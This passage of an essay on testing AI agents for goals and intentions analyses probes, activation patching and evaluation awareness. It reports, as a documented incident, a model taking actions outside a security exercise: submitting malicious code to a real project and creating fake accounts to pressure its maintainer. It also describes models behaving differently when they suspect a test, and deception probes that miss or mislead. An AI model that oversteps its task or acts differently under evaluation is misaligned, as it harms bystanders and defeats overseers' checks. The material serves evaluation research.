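A wrong move can come from a wrong aim, a mistaken picture of the grid or poor planning. To separate these causes, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at each step, placed the agent and the goal on their most likely squares, and computed the best moves on that map. If the goal is directly above the agent but the decoded map places it up and to the right, a move to the right is correct on the decoded map even though it is wrong on the true grid.

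On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct if the grid had matched the decoded map. Excluding empty grids, where the agent made no errors, the share was 88.4% in the grids with the fewest interior walls and 37.4% in the densest grids, where errors were most common. The researchers conclude that an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the grid explains a substantial fraction of the failures, and that those failures therefore do not show a lack of goal-directedness.

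But the true grid predicts the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every grid size. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, more moves should be right only on the map than only on the true grid. On 7-by-7 grids, the paper's figures imply that about 8.5% of moves were right only on the true grid and 1.3% only on the map. On 15-by-15 grids, each share is about 13%. In the talk, given before the final version of the paper, Sarti said it was "not so clear" whether behaviour agrees with the maps.

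The researchers think the map does worse because they reduced an uncertain estimate of each position to a single square. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. They interpret this as the agent planning while uncertain about the positions. However, allowing more candidates makes any move more likely to count as right, so the result should be compared with the result for random moves.

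The 57.9% figure needs a similar baseline. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so a wrong move will often be optimal on an incorrectly decoded map by chance. Scoring each wrong move on a map decoded from a different grid would measure how often this happens.

The probe may also place the goal too far to the right because the activations already favour moving right. The move would then fit the map even though the model had not used a mistaken goal position to choose it.

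### Decoding the next ten moves

To look for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. The labels were the moves the agent then made. They used 3,000 runs for training, 600 for validation and 300 for testing. They counted a prediction of length N as correct only if all the first N moves were right. Random guessing would succeed with probability 0.25ᴺ.

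The decoder is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and could in principle work out a route itself. To guard against this, the researchers had it predict all ten moves at once, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, reasoning that the larger ones should consistently do better if the decoder were solving the grid.

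The two-layer decoder did best overall. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those recorded after. The activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, with an accuracy of 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers infer that the model encodes multi-step plans before it reasons and mainly the next move afterwards.

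The evidence for information about the next move is good, but the evidence for longer plans is weaker. Agents often keep going in the same direction. If this one did so 65% of the time, a decoder that found only the next move and repeated it would get five in a row right about

0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.4%

of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. Predicting all the moves at once does not rule this out. A better baseline would repeat the predicted first move, and another would train the same decoder on the grid itself, much as Bush and colleagues compared their Sokoban probes with probes on the raw board.

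The comparison of decoder sizes is also a weak control, because a larger decoder may do worse just from overfitting the 3,000 runs. The 66.5% figure probably understates how far the model's choice is determined by then. The researchers note that after reasoning, the model assigns its chosen action a probability close to 1, so a perfect readout should predict that action almost every time.

### Changing the activations

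The probe locates the goal at least roughly, and apart from the useless key the agent mostly behaves as it should, so the next step is an intervention. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs in which no move was optimal in both grids and the agent moved correctly in each. They then copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other and checked whether the move changed.

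They tried this at layers 7, 15 and 23, on all the grid's tokens, on only the changed squares' tokens, and on the tokens just before and just after reasoning. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but according to the main text only at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the answer. The swap made no difference in 144 control runs, as expected.

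The researchers think the information is spread across layers, so probes can decode it but narrow edits cannot easily change it. They rightly leave the causal link between these representations and the agent's behaviour as an open challenge, since neither result settles it. After a single-layer edit at the end of the prompt, the model still has access to the original grid. Replacing the representations at every layer for all the grid's tokens is close to giving the model the other grid, so the change in move is unsurprising.

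In other language models too, information can be easy to decode but hard to use for steering the model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that how decisively an agent favoured an action was easy to decode. But adding a direction associated with a different action to the agent's internal state produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 or so reasoning tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The paper cautions that this does not show the information is unused. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that, in a model that plays a board game, a direction representing whose turn it is could be decoded in the middle layers but did not by itself drive the move. Information about the board became decisive only in late layers.

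Narrower edits can work, however. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), researchers gave a language model instructions for moving through space and patched its intermediate layers with activations from a different spatial state. Its answers shifted towards the path that state implied, most strongly at layers 14 to 18, while edits at the final layers had little effect. Removing spatial features lowered accuracy on this task by 14.5%, while removing non-spatial ones had a negligible effect. The layers that matter therefore seem to vary with the model and the task, and three layers are a small sample. Sarti proposed patching both the goal and the squares around it, because the decoded position is spread over several squares.

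## Language-model agents that can recognise a test

Developers test an agent before release because they expect it to behave in use as it did in the test. This is reasonable for the mouse, since nothing marks a test maze as a test. But language models learn from text that includes a lot about how people test AI, and their prompts often contain signs of a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient temptation. Test recognition, often called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator of AI models, warns that a model that has this ability and can deceive could appear harmless in tests and act differently after release.

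### Comparing a task with and without signs of a test

The developers' expectation is an invariance claim, like the claim that wall colour makes no difference to the mouse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls it evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for this in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

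A researcher can test the claim by giving the agent the same tasks with and without signs of evaluation. Suppose an agent that keeps a company's accounts can either report its own errors or hide them. In 200 tasks, it hides an error 4 times when the prompt mentions a test environment and 16 times when it does not, including 3 tasks where it hides the error in both versions. It therefore hides the error only without the signs in 13 tasks, and only with them in 1 task. McNemar's statistic is (13 − 1)² / 14 ≈ 10.3, well above the threshold of 3.84, so the signs almost certainly affect the agent's behaviour.

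The behaviour tested should be wrong in both versions. Breaking into a simulated computer is the assignment in a security exercise, but breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime, so a model may be right to treat the two differently. Test recognition can also bias results in either direction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a model may misbehave more than it would in real use if it takes its surroundings for a simulation, and less if it suspects a test of its conduct.

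Using the paired prompts is more reliable than comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Contrived scenarios probably arouse more suspicion, and they may also offer stronger temptations, so the two groups of runs may differ in more than suspicion. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Making a test more realistic usually changes other features too. Suppose a shared drive holds five files, one of them incriminating. Adding 2,000 ordinary files makes the drive more believable, but it also lengthens the input, makes the task harder and makes the incriminating file harder to find. If the agent then misbehaves less, it may not have found the file. One solution is to use four versions of the task, with a sparse or a full drive, each with or without a sentence announcing an evaluation. The number of files cannot explain a difference in behaviour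 between two versions with the same drive. The sentence may still affect behaviour by drawing attention to the model's conduct, so a useful control would be a different sentence that mentions conduct but not evaluation.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated setting that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built to be realistic. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish runs in this setting from real deployment data. This is encouraging, although a model's activations may encode the difference even if its answers do not reveal it. UK AISI also evaluated two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

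### A probe for test recognition

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking for test recognition in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote 203 yes-or-no questions about whether the model was aware of being evaluated, recorded the activations at the answer for both "yes" and "no", and used the average difference as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they averaged how far each token's activations lay along this direction.

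They built 480 probes this way, using six sets of training data at each of the model's 80 layers. They chose a probe at layer 23, which separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816 on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that tests models on facts about their own circumstances. Another probe scored 0.829 but did worse on other datasets.

| What ranks the prompts | AUROC |
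|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 0.816 |
| Probe trained on "yes" and "no" without the questions | 0.682 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues' controls only partly support their conclusion that the probe has learned meaningful features of test recognition instead of exploiting spurious correlations. A probe that learned only the difference between "yes" and "no" beat chance by more than half as much as the chosen probe did. The researchers also selected the layer using the same dataset on which they report the chosen probe's score, which probably inflates that score. A classifier trained on the prompts' wording would have been a stronger control than character counts.

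They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts from tests of deception. It classified as tests 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94.2% of prompts about deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of role-playing prompts and 37.0% of prompts that gave the model an incentive to lie. They take this as a sign that current safety tests already look artificial to models.

Length and format could explain much of this result. The comparison prompts are short instructions, such as a request for a ten-line poem, whereas the insider-trading prompts are long transcripts. The researchers inspected the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts and found that those classified as deployment tended to be slightly shorter, while those classified as tests often had more formatting. The probe also misclassified some ordinary requests that resembled benchmark maths questions. The 1,494 insider-trading prompts all follow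 one scenario, so the 100% is closer to one observation than to 1,494 independent ones. A better comparison would match test and deployment prompts for length, format and subject.

Finding out whether Llama's behaviour depends on the distinction would take an intervention. Apollo Research notes that evaluators of Mythos Preview steered that model's activations during alignment tests. Outside evaluators can do this only if developers give them access to the model's internals.

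### How often current models suspect a test

Suspicion of being tested has become much more common since that study. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced it in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

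Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test recognition connect to a concrete choice the model made. cheema reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, because considering a possibility is much easier than letting it shape a choice, and the tests also differed.

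cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That estimate matters a great deal. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, never misbehaves when it suspects one, and misbehaves at a rate q otherwise. The tester will observe a rate of only

(1 − 0.96) × q = 0.04q

so the true rate in unsuspecting runs is 25 times the observed one. If the tester sees no misbehaviour in 300 runs, only about 12 of those runs are informative about an unsuspecting model. The 95% upper limit on q is then 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%, instead of the 1% that 300 informative runs would give. If suspicion has no effect, the 1% limit still holds. The share of suspicious runs alone cannot tell the tester which limit to use.

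### Replaying the July 2026 incident

An incident at UK AISI led researchers to test the opposite error, in which a model treats real people as part of a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and that its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

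The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing something that should matter, as researchers do when they move the cheese. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions.

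The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued to prepare or attempt the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, which puts the true rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the researchers asked the model directly instead, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

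They also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but its restraint in the other 22 shows that it was not ignoring the summary altogether. A direct prohibition usually stopped it, while facts that should have led it to hold back did not.

A direct question may also make a model consider harm that it would not otherwise think about. The tested models explicitly considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

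Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches conclusions that let it continue the task. They listed 15 types of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. The pattern supports their suspicion, but the maintainer was a real person, so we would expect invalid arguments to favour the wrong answer anyway. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did.

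### Did the newer models improve?

To find out whether the incident was isolated, the same team built 100 simulated security exercises and tested eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
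| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might do worse in an easier scenario. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate could also be higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

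Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Both explanations could be partly right. Testing the newer models on these exercises with and without signs of an alignment evaluation would help to separate them.

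### What an alarm is worth

Before a release, a developer may also apply a deception probe to many test runs and count the alarms. Suppose the probe detects 95% of bad runs, gives false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and one run in 10,000 is bad. A million runs would then give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad runs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

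Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. Harmless runs are so much more common that a small share of them produces most of the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless runs. AUROC does not show whether a probe can achieve this, because it measures how well the probe ranks cases, regardless of how common the bad ones are.

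The alarms are still useful for deciding what to review, because reviewers would see 95% of the bad runs by reading about 1% of the transcripts. If a second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, both checks would flag about 90 bad runs and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the runs flagged by both would be bad. Two probes trained on similar data are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they may share a confounder.

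The number of alarms is less useful for judging whether a model is safe to release. In 10,000 test runs, the developer should expect one bad run and about 100 false alarms. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 10 from one batch to the next, so a difference of one would be impossible to notice. If one run in 100 were bad, there would be about 194 alarms, which would stand out. A count close to 100 is therefore good evidence that bad runs are not common, but it cannot distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

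Even this limited conclusion holds only if the probe's error rates are the same for the new model and tasks, and deception probes often fail under such shifts. Training a model against a probe can also make that probe unreliable. And if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the test will contain no bad runs for even an accurate probe to detect.

A paired test, which compares behaviour with and without signs of evaluation, addresses this last problem. If behaviour changes with the signs, the developer should not treat the rate of misbehaviour in recognisable tests as an estimate of the rate in use. If behaviour stays the same, the developer has better grounds for using that estimate, though the model might still be responding to an unnoticed sign that appears in both versions.

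### Would a developer's methods detect a higher risk?

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic draws on several kinds of evidence, including its alignment assessment, to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in its models. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher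 risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions during that process.

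Their doubt about detection bears directly on how much a reassuring result is worth. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, and its methods would give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the risk were low. If they would also give one 60% of the time when the risk was high, a reassuring result lowers the probability only to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

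If the methods would miss a high risk only 5% of the time, the same result would lower the probability of a high risk to 0.6%. A developer could estimate the miss rate by applying its methods to models with known faults, though those faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also has to be reconsidered for each new model. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, and that its advances weaken some of the claims in Anthropic's argument that the risk is low. Anthropic considers the remaining evidence sufficient to keep that rating.

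## What these tests can establish about intention

To test for intention, a researcher needs a definition that yields testable predictions. Under one such definition, an agent intends an outcome if it represents that outcome, expects its action to bring it about, and would act differently without that expectation. For example, if a new wall blocked its usual route through a maze, a mouse aiming for the corner would go another way, while a mouse with only a habit of going up and right would walk into the dead end. The definition does not mention consciousness, so researchers can apply it to a network without first deciding whether the network has a mind.

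### Predictions and reasons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is less demanding: people can attribute beliefs and goals to any system if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever happens in the bear's brain. But several attributions may predict equally well. "Seeks the corner" and "seeks the cheese" both fit a mouse's behaviour in its training mazes, and someone taking this stance has no reason to call either one the real goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that anyone who takes this view has to give up on measuring goals objectively.

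*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intentions in terms of its reasons for acting. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he would still start the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car, so he does not intend to destroy it.

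Some actions have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and she also ends up on a mailing list. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes Y that accounts for the choice. If π is the agent's policy, there must be an alternative π′ for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y held at the values π would produce]

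where U is the agent's utility, a measure of how much it values what happens. Once all three benefits are certain, keeping the money is at least as good for Alice as donating it. The mailing list does not belong to the smallest set, so she does not intend to join it.

The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, which researchers usually cannot read. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which researchers hold the outcome fixed and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility.

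They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. The agent that had learned to ignore the coin did not change course when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin. The first conclusion seems right, but putting a coin nearby does not guarantee that the agent gets it. A stricter test in the maze would be to put cheese on every square and see whether the mouse still went to the corner. But no training maze looks like that, and trained networks seldom act optimally on unfamiliar input, so a change in behaviour may come from confusion, as with the recoloured Boxing player, rather than from the goal already being met.

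Language models raise a similar problem. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. It stopped helping once the user would have the knowledge either way, so a naive reading of the test is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or the added sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. A control prompt in which the user named the explosive but didn't claim to know how to make it would show whether the name alone caused the refusal.

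### Why probes suit beliefs better than goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) aims to identify a system's attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards whole propositions. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network does not show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the complete proposition is found, it could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers's ideal is a thought log that records these attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A reliable log would directly show whether a system meets the first two conditions for intention, but no current method can produce one.

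Theories of what an internal state represents mostly rely on the information the state carries, which probes detect, and how the network uses it, which activation interventions test.

Chalmers points out that training a probe also requires correct labels. The simulator can supply them for the mouse's beliefs about the maze, but nobody has labels for what the mouse wants. A researcher who assumed a goal and labelled the data accordingly would get a probe for the assumed goal. Bush and colleagues partly avoided this problem in Sokoban by using the agent's later moves as labels, but this gave them probes for plans rather than goals. An agent would push a box down a corridor in the same way whether it wanted the box on the target or wanted the level to end.

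*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that high confidence in a statement goes with low confidence in its negation. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it when producing its output. The table combines these with the remaining conditions for intention.

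| Condition | Test that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probe with controls, scored on new levels | The probe may do the work itself |
| Coherence | Probe a statement and its negation | Coherent answers can still track a confounder |
| Uniformity | Apply the same probe in new settings | Covers only the settings tried |
| Use | Activation intervention | The edit may work by an unnatural route |
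| Expecting the action to cause the outcome | Probe for the results of chosen and rejected actions | A forecast need not be a reason for acting |
| Acting otherwise without that expectation | Block the route, or edit the expected result | Confusion can also change behaviour |

Researchers have tested some of these much more than others. The Sokoban experiments are good evidence of use. Lie detectors that also respond to obedience or to a persona's beliefs do badly on uniformity. Researchers have done little to test coherence in agents, although one simple check is whether a map decoded from an agent in a maze with one goal contains exactly one goal. They have also neglected expectation. The Sokoban probes predict what the agent will do, but not what it expects from the moves it rejects. A simulator could supply labels for the rejected moves too, by playing each one out.

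These tests cannot establish two of the requirements for intention. First, the agent must act differently in every situation where it does not expect the outcome, but a tester can try only some of those situations. Second, the agent must be pursuing the outcome itself, rather than something else that occurs with it in every situation the tester can create.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Even complete knowledge of the behaviour does not solve it. Let Φ be any bounded function that gives each state s a number, with 0 for states that end the episode. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

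r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, each state's Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the starting state s₀ is left:

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 10 for cheese, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 in an empty corner and 0 everywhere else. The new reward adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when the mouse enters the corner and subtracts 5 when it leaves. If the mouse leaves on the next move, the penalty comes one step later, so it is worth 4.5 at the time of entry and cancels the bonus. If the mouse stays for good, it loses 0.5 per step, and the discounted total of these losses is also 4.5. The best behaviour is therefore the same as for a mouse rewarded only for cheese, in this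 maze and in any other, even though someone who recovered this reward might report that the mouse likes entering the corner and hates leaving it.

This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about an optimal agent, because the same behaviour is optimal under both rewards, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer the agent's goal from the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains ambiguous about the reward given several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and which ambiguities affect later uses of the reward, such as training a policy. Even with infinite data, several rewards often fit equally well.

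Other ambiguities do affect predictions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal in one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem for a list R of rewards, one for each state. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

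P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states, under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state if the agent follows π. The inequality means that no single action leads, on average, to better states than the policy's own choice. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because all actions are then equally good. Usually many other rewards satisfy it too, including ones that would favour different actions in another maze.

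The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly. If it may also plan badly, even more goals fit its behaviour. A mouse that runs to the corner might want the corner and always choose the best action, or want to avoid the corner and always choose the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that favouring simple explanations does not solve this problem. "Choose the worst action" is hardly longer than "choose the best action", so a preference for short explanations does little to exclude the second account. Most people would still reject that account, but they would be relying on an assumption about how agents plan, not on the behaviour alone.

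### Choosing environments that separate the rewards

Amin and Singh reply that much of the ambiguity comes from watching the agent in only one environment. They set aside differences between reward functions that never affect behaviour in their setting. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which are the same rewards shifted and rescaled. The tester can reduce the remaining ambiguity by changing the environment and watching the agent again.

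Suppose the mouse values the cheese at c and the corner at k, reaching either ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the mouse chooses the corner when it is two steps further away than the cheese, then 0.9²k ≥ c, so the cheese is worth at most 81% as much as the corner. If it switches to the cheese when the corner is three steps further away, the cheese is worth at least 72.9% as much. If the tester can also add doors that open with any chosen probability, each new maze can halve the remaining range, so ten can narrow it about a thousandfold.

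Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the reward as fully as possible, if the tester can impose any transition rules on a fixed set of states and actions. If the tester must choose from a limited list, picking the most informative environment at each step works nearly as well as choosing the best possible set. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve ambiguity about the reward, and aims to generalise to new tasks.

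These proofs assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment for one fixed reward. They also assume the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, which excludes shaping rewards like the one for entering and leaving the corner. A constant reward still fits every observation, so the proofs guarantee recovering the reward only for agents that have some preference.

Trained networks often violate the first two assumptions. The maze mouse, for example, appeared to respond to straight-line distance, which an optimal mouse would ignore, and it may pursue different goals in different contexts. If a language model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a specially built environment may change the preferences the tester wants to measure. The method therefore works best for comparing a few named goals, as Brown and Young did with coloured shapes, and much less well for finding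 an unknown goal.

### A medical AI whose next choice is open

Knowing the goal is not enough to predict behaviour either. Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. It knows exactly how well each treatment works in its current environment. Researchers want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at its improved level.

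Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The table shows which treatments work for each type at present, and which would work with the second drug under two models the AI might have of the world.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works at present | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improved | B only | B only | B only |
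| 2 | Not improved | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Not improved | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Improved | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Not improved | Neither | B only | A only |
| Success rate of A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

At present, both models predict the same blood pressures and results, and both favour B, so further observation in this environment could not distinguish them. With the second drug, the first model favours B by 80% to 20%, and the second favours A by 80% to 40%. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure has already improved. They differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with improved blood pressure.

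Bellot and colleagues prove that a tester can rule out a choice exactly when some other choice does better under every model that fits the data. In this example, the tester compares the worst possible success rate for one treatment with the best possible rate for the other. The 40% of patients whose blood pressure has already improved will respond as before, while the other 60% could all recover or all fail. B works for all of that 40%, so its worst possible rate is 40%. A works for half of them, so its best possible rate is 20% + 60% = 80%. Since 40% is less than 80%, the tester cannot rule out A. A's worst possible rate is 20% and B's best is 100%, so the tester cannot rule out B either.

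The tester can predict the AI's choice when the drug changes less. Suppose 90% of patients already have improved blood pressure. B's successes in this group make up 80% of all patients, and A's make up 30%. Even if B fails with the remaining 10% of patients and A succeeds with all of them, B's success rate is 80% and A's is 40%. An AI that maximises success will therefore choose B, whichever of the possible models it has.

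Watching the AI in more environments can further narrow the range of choices it might make. If we know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, we can't rule out any choice. Some of the AI's beliefs also can't be inferred from any behaviour. One definition of fairness counts a decision as fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour can never show that it regards its decisions as unfair in this sense, because the behaviour always fits some model in which the AI regards them as fair.

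All of this assumes that the AI pursues the intended outcome. If it pursues a proxy instead, and nothing is known about how the proxy relates to that outcome, researchers can't use its behaviour to rule out any choice in the new environment. They face this situation when they suspect goal misgeneralization. Amin and Singh take the workings of the environment as known and solve for the reward, while Bellot and colleagues mostly take the reward as known and ask what the agent's beliefs might be. A tester who knows neither the workings of the environment nor the reward has a harder problem than either paper solves.

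### Recovering the agent's model of the world

Two networks that behave identically can compute their choices differently, so looking inside could in principle distinguish the two medical models. There is also reason to expect a capable agent to have a model of its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate one. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices alone.

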